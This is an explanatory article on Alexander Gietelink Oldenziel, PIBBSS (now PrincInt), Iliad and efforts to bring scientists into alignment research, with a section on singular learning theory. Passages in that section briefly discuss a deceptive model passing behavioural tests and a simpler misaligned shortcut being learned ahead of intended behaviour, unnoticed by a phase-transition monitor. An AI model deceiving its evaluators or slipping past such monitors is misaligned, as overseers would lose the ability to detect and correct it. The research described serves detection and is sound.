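# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, PIBBSS and interdisciplinary alignment research

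## Who Gietelink Oldenziel is, what PIBBSS does, and what links them

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel works on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Gietelink Oldenziel has a background in mathematics and, as of August 2026, runs Iliad, a nonprofit for theoretical alignment research. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a research initiative that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety, mostly by paying them to spend a few months on a project with a mentor. Gietelink Oldenziel joined the PIBBSS board in 2024, and Iliad and PIBBSS ran research programmes together in 2026.

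Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, accidents and government policy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Much of that work involves training existing models and testing them for bad behaviour. Agent foundations, by contrast, is conceptual and mathematical work on what agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment are. A typical problem is embedded agency. Textbook decision theory describes an agent that picks actions from outside its environment, like a chess player looking at a board. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about. Other things in that world can alter it, and it cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than itself. Researchers in agent foundations try to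 work out what good reasoning means for such an agent.

### Gietelink Oldenziel's career

In October 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel was on the team that launched Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour) to alignment. Timaeus described them in its launch announcement as a doctoral student at University College London who handled strategy and outreach. In a 2024 funding appeal, PIBBSS said the doctorate was in theoretical computer science.

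In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 461* that Timaeus's researchers had joined people from UK AISI's alignment team to form a new nonprofit, Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, the founders found that a software verification startup already had the name, and Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Sequent would become Resolution. It is unclear whether Gietelink Oldenziel still had a post at Timaeus by then, but two months later they were executive director of Iliad.

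Iliad started in May 2025 and had 15 to 20 full-time staff by August 2026. It runs courses, fellowships and conferences, has its own research team, and incubates other research organisations and an academic journal. Its main course is the Iliad Intensive, four weeks of full-time teaching on alignment, learning theory, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network), agency and safety guarantees. About 16 people took the first Intensive, in London in April 2026, and about 37 took the one in Berkeley that August. Applications per cohort rose tenfold between April and September. Iliad's director of education credits much of the course to the network Gietelink Oldenziel had built, since around 15 people each wrote the part they knew best. The director also says the teachers wrote almost every module of the first course within two days of teaching it.

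Some of that haste comes from a belief that superintelligence may be near. Gietelink Oldenziel argued in September 2026 that AI systems may already be improving themselves in a strong sense, and that superintelligence by Christmas 2026 was plausible if the companies kept racing. They acknowledged that this was much faster than any other forecast, including ones people had called outrageous. In an August 2026 announcement, Iliad gave short timelines as the reason for opening three extra fellowship cohorts before the end of the year.

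These posts appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. Gietelink Oldenziel says most of their writing is in "short-forms", running threads of brief notes, rather than titled essays. They also endorse Crocker's rules on their profile, which means they invite others to be blunt with them. Their essays range from NATO's military edge to an October 2026 comparison of Timaeus's research agenda with that of Simplex, an organisation that came out of PIBBSS.

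### What PIBBSS does

Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. Ammann (2022), in *PIBBSS*, described the aim as bringing knowledge into AI alignment from the fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. Biological and social systems such as evolution, brains, markets and legal systems all produce or regulate intelligent behaviour, and people have studied them for much longer than they have studied alignment. The organisation, now called PrincInt, gives example questions on its home page, such as what developmental biology can teach about alignment and how existing law applies to new risks from AI.

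By 2024 PIBBSS had a more specific argument for this. Civil engineers can draw on a mature science to state how much weight a bridge will bear and how unlikely it is to fail below that load, but nobody can make a comparable statement about an advanced AI system. PIBBSS saw two ways to make this possible. Engineers could design a system from the top down so that it can act only in ways they have specified as safe, or scientists could learn enough about how training shapes a network to predict its behaviour with confidence, both in training and in use. PIBBSS focused its own research on the second. It agreed with purely theoretical groups that alignment needs new concepts, but thought that experiments on present models would help to find them. It also criticised mainstream interpretability researchers for attaching meanings to patterns inside a network without trying hard enough to show statistically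 that the patterns are more than coincidence.

This is narrower than the founding question. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger training programme for alignment researchers, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 and wrote under its funding appeal that it seemed to be moving from speculative research towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake because the field needs somewhere for "weird ideas". His concern applies more to the in-house research than to the fellowship, which still takes applicants from ecology, linguistics, political theory and the humanities.

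The summer fellowship has run every year since 2022. It pairs researchers, who typically have or are pursuing a doctorate, with mentors who work on alignment. Applicants do not need to have a project already. They submit a written application and then have several interviews, in which they and PIBBSS settle on a mentor and a proposal that connects their field to AI safety. Fellows then work on the project full-time for about three months, with a retreat at the start and a symposium at the end. Cohorts have about 20 people. In 2024 the fellowship moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers. This gave fellows more contact with the wider field, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year.

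PIBBSS's three-month fellowship is short for someone who has to learn a new subject first. In January 2024 PIBBSS added an affiliate programme, which supports established researchers for six to twelve months at $6,000 to $10,000 a month. PIBBSS had noticed that senior people from theoretical subjects often lack practice in machine learning engineering, so it pairs them with engineers to build and run the experiments. Its six affiliates in 2024 included Fernando Rosas, a specialist in complex systems with more than 125 journal articles, who recalled that he had no idea how to get started in AI safety before he went to a PIBBSS retreat. PIBBSS estimated that an extra fellow cost about $30,000 for three months, and an affiliate about $50,000 for six.

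The retreat that got Rosas involved was one of more than 15 research events PIBBSS had held by then. Others included a workshop on agent foundations in October 2023, a five-day event on the physics of information in March 2024, and a hackathon that June on computational mechanics, a theory from physics about the structure needed to predict a process. PIBBSS also invites researchers to give public talks in a speaker series and has run reading groups.

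Ammann stepped down as director in 2024 to join a safety programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. Lucas Teixeira took over research and Dušan Nešić took over operations. It is unclear whether both still lead the organisation in late 2026. By January 2026, PIBBSS had shortened its name to Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though the fellowship keeps the old acronym. PrincInt then advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety, held jointly with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. The newest programme is a winter fellowship in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027, the first in the Southern Hemisphere. Fellows are offered $3,000 a month plus accommodation. PIBBSS reports more than 73 alumni in all.

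### The record of links, 2023 to 2026

Gietelink Oldenziel's earliest link to PIBBSS is a dialogue published on LessWrong in November 2023 with Ammann, then director of PIBBSS, and a third researcher, Matt MacDermott. They discussed the future of agent foundations, including whom the field should recruit. The dialogue was a collaboration between individuals and gave Gietelink Oldenziel no position at PIBBSS.

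In 2024, Gietelink Oldenziel collaborated on a paper that tested computational mechanics on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their co-authors included Teixeira and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who was a PIBBSS affiliate and later founded Simplex. PIBBSS provided engineering support for Shai's experiments. The paper lists Gietelink Oldenziel under University College London and Timaeus, so they did not work on it as a member of PIBBSS.

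Gietelink Oldenziel's formal role at PIBBSS dates from 1 July 2024. Nora Ammann announced in *New Executive Team & Board* that PIBBSS had set up a board to support the change of leadership and that he would sit on it. The other members were Ammann; Tan Zhi Xuan, an MIT doctoral student who had been close to PIBBSS from the beginning; Ben Goldhaber, the director of FAR Labs; and Gabriel Weil, a law professor and former fellow. The board was to support and advise PIBBSS on research and strategy. It is unclear whether Gietelink Oldenziel is still on the board in late 2026.

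PIBBSS particularly wanted Gietelink Oldenziel's help with finding people. In the 2024 appeal it called them "an excellent advisor to our research scouting efforts" and credited them with bringing two academics into AI safety, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the physicist Paul Riechers. It also wrote that by scouting Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel had originated developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. That is generous credit for a research programme, and PIBBSS gave it while raising money on the strength of its advisers. Developmental interpretability was already part of Timaeus's plans in October 2023, nine months before Gietelink Oldenziel joined the board. The case is therefore evidence of Gietelink Oldenziel's ability to spot talented people, and it supports the general idea of recruiting academics, but it can't be credited to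 PIBBSS's own programmes.

ODYSSEY, a five-day conference on theoretical alignment in Berkeley, linked Gietelink Oldenziel and PIBBSS in August 2025. Timaeus listed PIBBSS and Simplex as partners, and the conference announcement is among Gietelink Oldenziel's posts on LessWrong.

The two organisations then began to recruit together. From 5 January to 13 February 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad held a research residency in London for people with a doctorate, or equivalent experience, in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. PIBBSS offered residents $6,000 to $15,000 for the six weeks, depending on seniority, and about 35 possible topics, from the geometry of neural networks to voting theory and embedded agency. Each resident was to leave with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. The residency was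 designed to lead to longer work on alignment, since a mathematician with no salary after the six weeks would presumably go back to mathematics.

This was a collaboration between institutions, and Gietelink Oldenziel's personal role in it is hard to establish. The call for applicants doesn't name any mentors. In early 2026, PrincInt's home page listed Gietelink Oldenziel among its "researchers, mentors, and advisors", without specifying which they were. A board member would count as an advisor, so the listing doesn't prove that they have mentored a PIBBSS fellow. Shared interests don't prove it either. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor and 2024 fellow, planned to steer students towards singular learning theory, which Timaeus works on, but he could have come to the subject in many ways.

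The residency was a pilot. Iliad's February 2026 post *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, which also appears on Gietelink Oldenziel's profile, describes how Iliad split the residency into a taught course and a three-month research fellowship. Iliad ran the fellowship with PrincInt from June to August 2026, and it is their latest joint programme on record. PrincInt also held its own PIBBSS Fellowship in London that summer. Iliad selects for strength in mathematics and related theoretical sciences, and does not require a doctorate. The PIBBSS Fellowship is open to anyone whose subject bears on complex or intelligent behaviour, such as evolutionary biology or the philosophy of mind.

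## Should alignment recruit established scientists from other fields?

Gietelink Oldenziel argued for recruiting outsiders in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a November 2023 dialogue with Ammann and MacDermott. The three assumed that agent foundations was worth doing and discussed how to strengthen it. They used the term broadly, to include work far from the decision theory and logic favoured at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that did much of the early alignment research). All three wanted the field to try many approaches, but they differed more on how to find people to pursue them.

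### Pockets of deep expertise

Gietelink Oldenziel's argument starts from a view of how science progresses, citing Schubert's essay on "pockets of predictability". For most of history people could not predict much about the world, so they doubted that systematic study would be useful. But a few systems, such as the planets, were simple enough to understand with the tools of the day, and science expanded from there. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks expertise is similarly uneven. Small groups spend years building very specific knowledge, and outsiders can't easily judge it. A group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, which leaves it with nothing to show anyone who wants the whole problem solved. Some people who claim deep expertise are frauds or are working on the wrong thing. Gietelink Oldenziel estimated that 90 to 95% of academic science and engineering is irrelevant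 or bad, and called that estimate conservative.

They concluded that alignment should behave like a venture capital fund and back a broad range of very specific bets. They thought the field was using a tiny fraction of the world's scientific talent, and that many of the promising young people it did attract were wasting their energy reinventing existing ideas.

If 5 to 10% of academic work is useful, a funder who picked twenty academics at random would get one or two good ones. The plan therefore depends on choosing well, but Gietelink Oldenziel argues that outsiders can't tell which groups are good. Funders of alignment theory may also wait many years to learn whether a result mattered, whereas venture capitalists eventually find out which companies made money.

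The complaint about reinvention has some support, including from an exchange in *All of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Comments + Replies* about finite factored sets, an approach to causality that came out of alignment research. David Reber, another commenter, pointed out that many academics were already working on the same question of how to study causes when nobody has specified the variables in advance. Posts about finite factored sets did not seem to mention them. Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that the academics had got there first, because he had skimmed the survey Reber linked and saw nothing in it beyond the standard theory. Reber agreed that the two frameworks were different, but replied that "It's hard to improve on a field you aren't familiar with."

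Gietelink Oldenziel thinks that ideas rather than money attract academics. An academic has spent years honing particular skills, and will move to a new problem only if it looks tractable, interesting and suited to those skills. MacDermott had suggested a course on agent foundations, and Gietelink Oldenziel thought it should aim to show academics that the field has intellectual substance. They compared this with Euclid's geometry, which has almost no direct applications but gave Descartes, Newton and Kant a model of theoretical progress.

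One reader found the whole discussion disappointing because the three participants had talked about mentoring and grants without looking at any technical problems. The reader thought that hoping for newcomers with totally new agendas showed an unwarranted "level of helplessness", and that a field-builder should first have a view on which problems matter. The reader suggested some, such as how to define a goal with limited scope. People have such goals all the time, but nobody knows how to describe them formally, and a good definition might help in building AI systems that accept correction. One participant agreed and said the dialogue had been an experiment with a new feature of the website.

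I think the reader is right. Gietelink Oldenziel's own account of academics implies that recruiters need a list of problems before they can offer a mathematician one that suits their methods. By 2026 PIBBSS and Iliad had such a list in the topics for their residency.

### The risk of speeding up AI

Gietelink Oldenziel looks for three things in a recruit. First, they should really care about alignment, so that they don't go off to make AI more capable or use "safety" as a label for whatever they already wanted to do. Second, they should believe that alignment is a deep technical problem that experiments alone won't solve. Third, they should accept that deep learning works. Gietelink Oldenziel was surprised at how many researchers in AI departments did not. A commenter found this understandable, because many of them had built careers on clever improvements to language benchmarks and then saw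 a three-sentence prompt to GPT-4 do better. These criteria all test attitude, so they would help a funder avoid unsuitable people but not distinguish deep expertise from an imitation of it.

The worry about capabilities applies to outreach in general. Gietelink Oldenziel has acknowledged in another comment that theoretical insight into agency and intelligence has a real chance of leading to more capable AI. When Timaeus launched in 2023, it wanted to recruit established scientists because AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and it accepted that this might speed up AI development. But it argued that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk on their own as the danger became more visible, so they would get involved anyway, and outreach would affect only when they started to contribute and what they worked on.

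Events since then suggest that Timaeus was right about the scientists. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, a six-week programme in late 2025, was set up partly because many mathematicians wanted to contribute. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal and announced that he would go to OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. He is also scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial US$10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving.

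This supports Timaeus's reply but weakens the case for recruitment programmes. If scientists are coming anyway, a programme can only bring them in sooner or point them at better problems. The original worry also remains, because a mathematician who learns how language models work in order to make them safe can use the same knowledge to make them more powerful, and Tsimerman will be working at a company that builds them. Timaeus hoped to manage this risk with advice from other alignment researchers and new institutional arrangements.

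Gietelink Oldenziel says that deep expertise takes years to build, which is hard to reconcile with their later forecast of superintelligence by Christmas 2026. This could also be a reason to prefer established scientists, who already have that expertise. Even so, anyone who joined the 11-week fellowship that Iliad (2026) announced for October would finish at about the forecast date.

### How to bring them in

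MacDermott was optimistic because people had spent very little time on the mathematics of agency, so nobody had much evidence that it was too hard. MacDermott wanted many people with different expertise to try, in the hope that a few would discover something important. But a professor is unlikely to sign up for a training programme such as MATS, so MacDermott proposed "Reverse MATS", in which a junior alignment researcher would work as a research assistant for an experienced scientist in, say, information theory or complexity science. Together they would look for a connection between the scientist's subject and alignment.

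The junior partner would know things that the senior one might miss. For example, alignment researchers take for granted that a trained model may not end up pursuing the goal its training rewarded. A busy scientist who had never come across this idea could develop a whole research programme that fails because of it. MacDermott expected to approach scientists one at a time, starting with those who worked in closely related areas or already had some interest in alignment, as he believed was true of Murfet. Cold approaches would be much harder. MacDermott knew of no introduction to the subject that was respectable enough for an academic to use to justify a project.

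Ammann agreed with the diagnosis but did not want the plan to centre on junior helpers, and put more weight on workshops, retreats and personal networks, where experts could see for themselves how their knowledge applies. PIBBSS's fellowship is closer to this approach, while its affiliate programme is closer to MacDermott's idea, except that the helpers are engineers.

Ammann also gave a different reason for wanting outsiders. Every science ignores some details of what it studies, and nobody yet knows which details of agency are safe to ignore. A biologist and a logician will leave out different things, so where their accounts agree, they are less likely to be making the same mistake. Ammann called this triangulation. Triangulation requires people with different methods to work on the same questions and talk to each other. Ammann also wanted close ties with applied work such as interpretability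 and model testing.

Those ties matter because newcomers can become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" without connecting them to AI risk, which Ammann had seen happen. MacDermott suggested explaining the basic problems of alignment to newcomers and letting them decide whether studying agency was the right way to approach those problems. A commenter disagreed with Ammann and wanted more people puzzling over agency for its own sake. Shannon, Darwin and Faraday all did open-ended work before they had their theories, and pressing everyone in a field towards the same few problems may lead them to think alike.

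Another commenter compared agent foundations with climate science. Most climate scientists hope to reduce the harm from climate change, but spend their time trying to understand how the climate works. They choose a problem because the answer might help, occasionally recheck that belief, and otherwise follow their curiosity. This seems a reasonable way to work, but the comparison leaves out that climate scientists can find their mistakes by measuring the actual climate. Theorists who study idealised agents may have no comparable check, and so have more need to talk to applied researchers, as Ammann wanted them to.

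### The results of PIBBSS's fellowships

PIBBSS accepted 18 fellows in 2023, with about three more years of research experience on average than the 2022 fellows. It had 11 mentors, some of whom took two fellows, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. PIBBSS allowed this only for people it trusted to work independently, and thought it had gone well. This is one reason to recruit experienced researchers into a field short of mentors.

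Some of the projects tried to apply knowledge from other fields directly to AI. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behavior of army ants, ran experiments to see whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single model lacks. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who later joined the board, proposed strict liability and punitive damages to make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including uninsurable ones. Weil's problem suited his existing methods well, although Gietelink Oldenziel's preference for people who believe in technical theory might have ruled out the project.

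Knowledge did not always transfer so well. One fellow concluded that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may be of no use for interpreting AI systems. The fellow still thought that biological and artificial networks might share certain regularities, and that the geometry of activity across many neurons was worth studying. In a three-month project, fellows can find out with fairly little effort which methods fail, and this is useful provided they publish the results.

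In 2024, 6 of the 8 mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, and 8 of 9 said they were somewhat or pretty likely to mentor again. PIBBSS chose as one of its highlights the work of Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research. Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break a network's activity into separate features. He found that some of these features, which researchers often treat as independent, occur together far more often than they would if they were independent.

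These ratings show that most mentors were pleased, and mentors are well placed to judge whether a project produced anything. But the ratings can't show what difference the fellowship made, because nobody knows what the fellows would have done without it. PIBBSS selects people who already want to work on AI safety, and some would have found another way in. Mentors who have spent three months on a project may also judge it kindly. The sample is also tiny: if two of the six satisfied mentors had given slightly lower ratings, half of the ratings would have been below 7. PIBBSS could learn more by comparing the fellows' careers with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.

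PIBBSS also concluded that more senior fellows had produced more sophisticated and complete research in 2024. But it had made other changes that year, any of which could have improved the research. It hired a dedicated programme director, and fellows spent three months together in London, whereas the previous cohort had spent six weeks together in Prague.

Average ratings may be the wrong measure. If Gietelink Oldenziel is right that a few bets will produce most of the value, a programme could achieve little even if nearly all its mentors were pleased, and one that disappointed most of them could still find a person who changes the field. The programme should then be judged by what its best alumni go on to do. PIBBSS reports that its alumni have taken roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research, but an academic job could be the one the fellow had before the programme.

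### Yevgeny Liokumovich

Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician who worked on singular learning theory in the 2024 fellowship, kept his academic job. He is a geometer who has published many papers in leading journals. PIBBSS considered his move into a research agenda that suited his expertise a significant effect of the fellowship, since it might not have happened otherwise.

By late 2026 Liokumovich listed AI safety first among his research interests, ahead of geometry. He was looking for master's and doctoral students to work on the mathematics of AI safety, and his group included the postdocs jointly funded by the Fields Institute and PrincInt. From September to December he taught a graduate course with room for 60 students, described on the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* page. Its topics include the theory of deep learning, the geometry of neural activity,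 safety guarantees, and agency and decision theory, and each student is meant to finish with a new research project. The suggested reading includes the Iliad Intensive curriculum.

This is good evidence for recruiting established scientists in particular. A professor can run a graduate course and supervise students, which a recent PhD graduate usually can't, so one successful recruit may bring in many more.

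It is weaker evidence that PIBBSS caused the change, because Liokumovich already had an AI safety preprint in January 2024, about five months before the fellowship began. The preprint was about whether AI agents that don't seek power stay that way when conditions change slightly, and he wrote it with E. R. Gunter and the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna. PIBBSS may still have steered him towards problems closer to geometry, and it has since helped by co-funding the postdocs. But he was interested before he arrived, like the scientists MacDermott thought easiest to recruit. Tsimerman, at the same university, also turned to AI safety, and neither news report on his move mentions PIBBSS.

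### Conferences from 2024 to 2026

Gietelink Oldenziel has also tried to bring academics and alignment researchers together at conferences. In *Announcing ILIAD*, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) invited people to five days of mathematical alignment research in Berkeley, and about 120 came. The conference had tracks on subjects such as singular learning theory, agent foundations and computational mechanics, and participants could also propose their own sessions. Confirmed speakers included James Crutchfield, the physicist who pioneered computational mechanics, and two PIBBSS affiliates, Shai and Rosas. Although Ammann was involved, the announcement does not list PIBBSS as an organiser.

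The conference also produced a small journal. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), Gietelink Oldenziel and the physicist Jess Riedel said they hoped it would reduce the mutual suspicion between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and ignore earlier literature, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel saw substantial truth in many of these complaints. The first issue had nine papers and took more than eight months. The editors had picked reviewers at random from the people who submitted papers, so reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. For the second issue, the editors planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and to finish within two months.

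Gietelink Oldenziel announced two more conferences in 2025, and both had successors in 2026.

| Conference | Date and place | Organiser | PIBBSS's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | August–September 2024, Berkeley | Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel announced it | No formal part on record; two affiliates on the list of speakers |
| Agent Foundations 2025 | March 2025, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), Pittsburgh | No organisation named | None on record |
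| ILIAD2: ODYSSEY | August 2025, Berkeley | Iliad | Partner, according to Timaeus |
| Agent Foundations 2026 | March 2026, CMU | Iliad | None on record |
| ILIADIII: AENEID | August 2026, Berkeley | Iliad | None on record |

The CMU meetings are much smaller than the Berkeley ones. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* was for 30 to 40 people, with topics such as embedded agency and how an agent with limited computing power should reason. Iliad, which now runs the series, called the 2026 meeting the third. The first was probably the agent foundations workshop that PIBBSS helped to organise in 2023.

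Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at AENEID, up from about 120 at the first Berkeley conference. It did not mention PrincInt in its announcement, although the two were running their summer fellowship together in London at the time.

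## Mathematics, physics and biology in the study of how networks learn

Before Timaeus existed, Gietelink Oldenziel and Murfet helped write the plan for its main line of research, developmental interpretability. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed watching a network's structure form instead of taking the finished network apart. They compared this with developmental biology, which explains an organism by following its growth from an embryo. More of the plan's technical content comes from mathematics and physics. Algebraic geometry provides singular learning theory, and statistical physics provides the ideas of free energy and phase transitions.

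### Singular learning theory and free energy

The parameters of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. Classical statistics assumes that every setting of them gives a different model, so that enough data will single out one setting. This assumption fails for neural networks. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by u and then by v. If the right answer is always six times the input, the settings u = 2, v = 3 and u = 1, v = 6 are equally good, as is any other pair whose product is 6. The best settings form a curve, and moving along it doesn't change the output.

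Sumio Watanabe's theory measures this freedom with the learning coefficient, λ. For small ε, the volume of settings whose loss (a measure of error) is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the data fixed both u and v, λ would be 1, and halving ε would halve the volume. Since the data fix only their product, λ is ½, and halving ε leaves about 71% of the volume. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer things about it have to be exactly right.

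Algebraic geometry is used because the best settings can form shapes that cross themselves or have sharp corners, which makes the volume hard to calculate. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) trace the volume rule to a 1964 theorem by Hironaka, which shows how to replace such shapes with simpler ones.

The theory is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every setting a probability and updates all the probabilities as data arrive. The free energy F of a group of similar settings is minus the logarithm of the weight the learner gives that group, so a lower F means a more probable group. For large amounts of data,

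F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data points, L is the loss per data point and λ is the learning coefficient. The cost of errors grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. The approximation leaves out some smaller terms.

Suppose a network could learn either of two solutions. Solution A is simple and slightly inaccurate, with L = 0.10 and λ = 2. Solution B is more accurate and more complex, with L = 0.08 and λ = 10. These numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

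| Data points | F for A | F for B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 13.8 = 113.8 | 80 + 69.1 = 149.1 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 18.4 = 1,018.4 | 800 + 92.1 = 892.1 | B |

The preferred solution switches from A to B near n = 3,230. Within about 260 data points, A goes from ten times as probable as B to a tenth as probable. This is a phase transition in the theory's sense, meaning a change in which kind of solution is preferred as the data increase.

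### What a switch could reveal

Hoogland and colleagues hoped that detecting such switches would show developers when a network acquires a new ability, and which of its parameters are involved. If the ability were dangerous, such as deception, developers could intervene or stop the training run. Behavioural tests might miss deception, because a deceptive model could answer the test questions well.

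The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a stronger case in the comments. Developers can extrapolate a network's behaviour while it changes slowly between transitions, but extrapolation fails at a transition, so that is when they most need a warning. Another commenter asked whether the warning could come before the transition. Murfet replied that in a toy model λ had changed before the training and test results did, but he did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

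Gietelink Oldenziel also co-wrote the position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) with seven others. It starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Most alignment methods, including training on human preferences, change the data and shape the internal structure only indirectly. Suppose B in the example is the behaviour that developers intended and A is a simple but misaligned shortcut. A Bayesian learner will favour A until it has enough data, even though B fits the data better, so the danger is that it switches to B too late.

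The switch could take a long time if the shortcut fails only in rare cases. With a loss gap of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the switch in the example would happen at about 527,000 data points instead of about 3,230. Until then, a monitor for phase transitions would detect nothing wrong.

The argument depends on misaligned solutions being simpler than aligned ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is reasonable to expect, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, but it is a conjecture about λ for real models. They also consider the view that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. They answer that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to dangerous pressures. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory of deep learning, but a weaker reason to think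 that singular learning theory is the right one.

### Are transitions common enough to matter?

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways their plan could fail. Transitions might account for only a small part of a network's structure, or happen so often that nobody could identify the important ones. Each might involve most of the network, which would leave researchers with the original problem. Or they might produce separate structures that nobody could combine into an account of the whole network.

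Four months after its launch, Timaeus reported that it had found discrete stages, some of them previously hidden, in the training of a language model with 3 million parameters and a smaller network trained on linear regression. The stages were not always fast when measured in training steps, so Timaeus started to call them "developmental stages", as biologists do. It expected enough structure to form in stages to make the approach worthwhile, but not all of it. The slower stages weaken Wentworth's argument, which depends on sudden change, although a slow change that nobody notices could still be dangerous.

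Abrupt changes do occur in larger models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports measurements at 19 points in the training of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. Two measures of how the network processes its input jumped together between steps 256 and 512. The paper's definition of a phase differs from the one in singular learning theory, so its results can't confirm Watanabe's account of why such jumps happen.

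Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting research agendas in the field but was not convinced that it should centre on phase transitions. Kosoy thought it more important that singular learning theory might explain generalisation, or how a network behaves on data it has not seen. *You Are What You Eat* and Timaeus's later experiments concentrate on generalisation.

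### Bayesian theory and real training

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian learning, which would take far too much computation. SGD takes a small random batch of data, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that batch, and repeats. A training run therefore follows a single path through the possible settings. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that this was a problem, since physicists don't speak of phase transitions in a single particle. They conjectured that transitions in Bayesian learning and in SGD are related because the same loss geometry underlies both. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, still described the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD.

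Guillaume Corlouer studied the gap during PIBBSS's 2023 summer fellowship and later as an affiliate. Teixeira managed the research, and Gietelink Oldenziel was among those who commented on it. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024) used models with only one or two parameters, which allow a direct comparison between SGD and the Bayesian prediction.

In one model, the loss had two lowest points, one in a sharp valley and one in a flat valley. With a high enough learning rate (the size of each training step), almost all the SGD runs escaped from the sharp valley to the flat one, as the theory predicts. When both valleys were flat but one was flatter, no SGD run escaped from the less flat valley during the simulation, although the Bayesian learner eventually settled on the flatter one.

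The two-parameter models showed a similar split. The best settings formed a line with one especially flat point. If the loss rose steeply enough on either side of the line, SGD zigzagged along it to the flattest point. If the loss was flat in both directions, SGD stopped wherever it reached the line. Corlouer explained this by showing that the random variation between batches, which moves SGD around, shrinks toward zero in flat directions.

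These models are far simpler than a neural network, and Corlouer trained them on artificial data. But they are enough to show that SGD doesn't always end up where the Bayesian theory predicts, even after very long training.

In *Almost Bayesian*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) tried to work out the difference. They treated the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. According to their theory, SGD settles into a version of the Bayesian distribution adjusted for how accessible each region is. The adjustment depends on λ. Like Corlouer, they found that flat regions slow SGD down.

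To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on an artificial data set and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than their approximation to Bayesian learning did. After the adjustment, the two distributions were almost the same, with a divergence of 0.009, where 0 would be a perfect match. This close match is a little less impressive because they chose the scale of the adjustment by checking how well different values fitted the SGD results.

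They also found that the theory described how far the parameters drifted in three small language models and three image models. The theory applies to plain SGD, and only if training reaches an approximately steady state. It does not fully cover Adam, a more elaborate method often used to train language models. It also gives no general way to convert data points into training steps, so nobody can use the free energy formula to calculate when a real network will switch.

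Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others that gives more direct evidence that SGD can follow the predicted order. Transformers learning linear regression first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a solution with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so they estimate a local version of it by varying the parameters near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues, most of them at Timaeus, checked these estimates against another measure of complexity, compressibility, in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed each model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, until its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress,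 and for reduced precision the relationship was linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates measure something real, but does not show that they can identify a particular ability.

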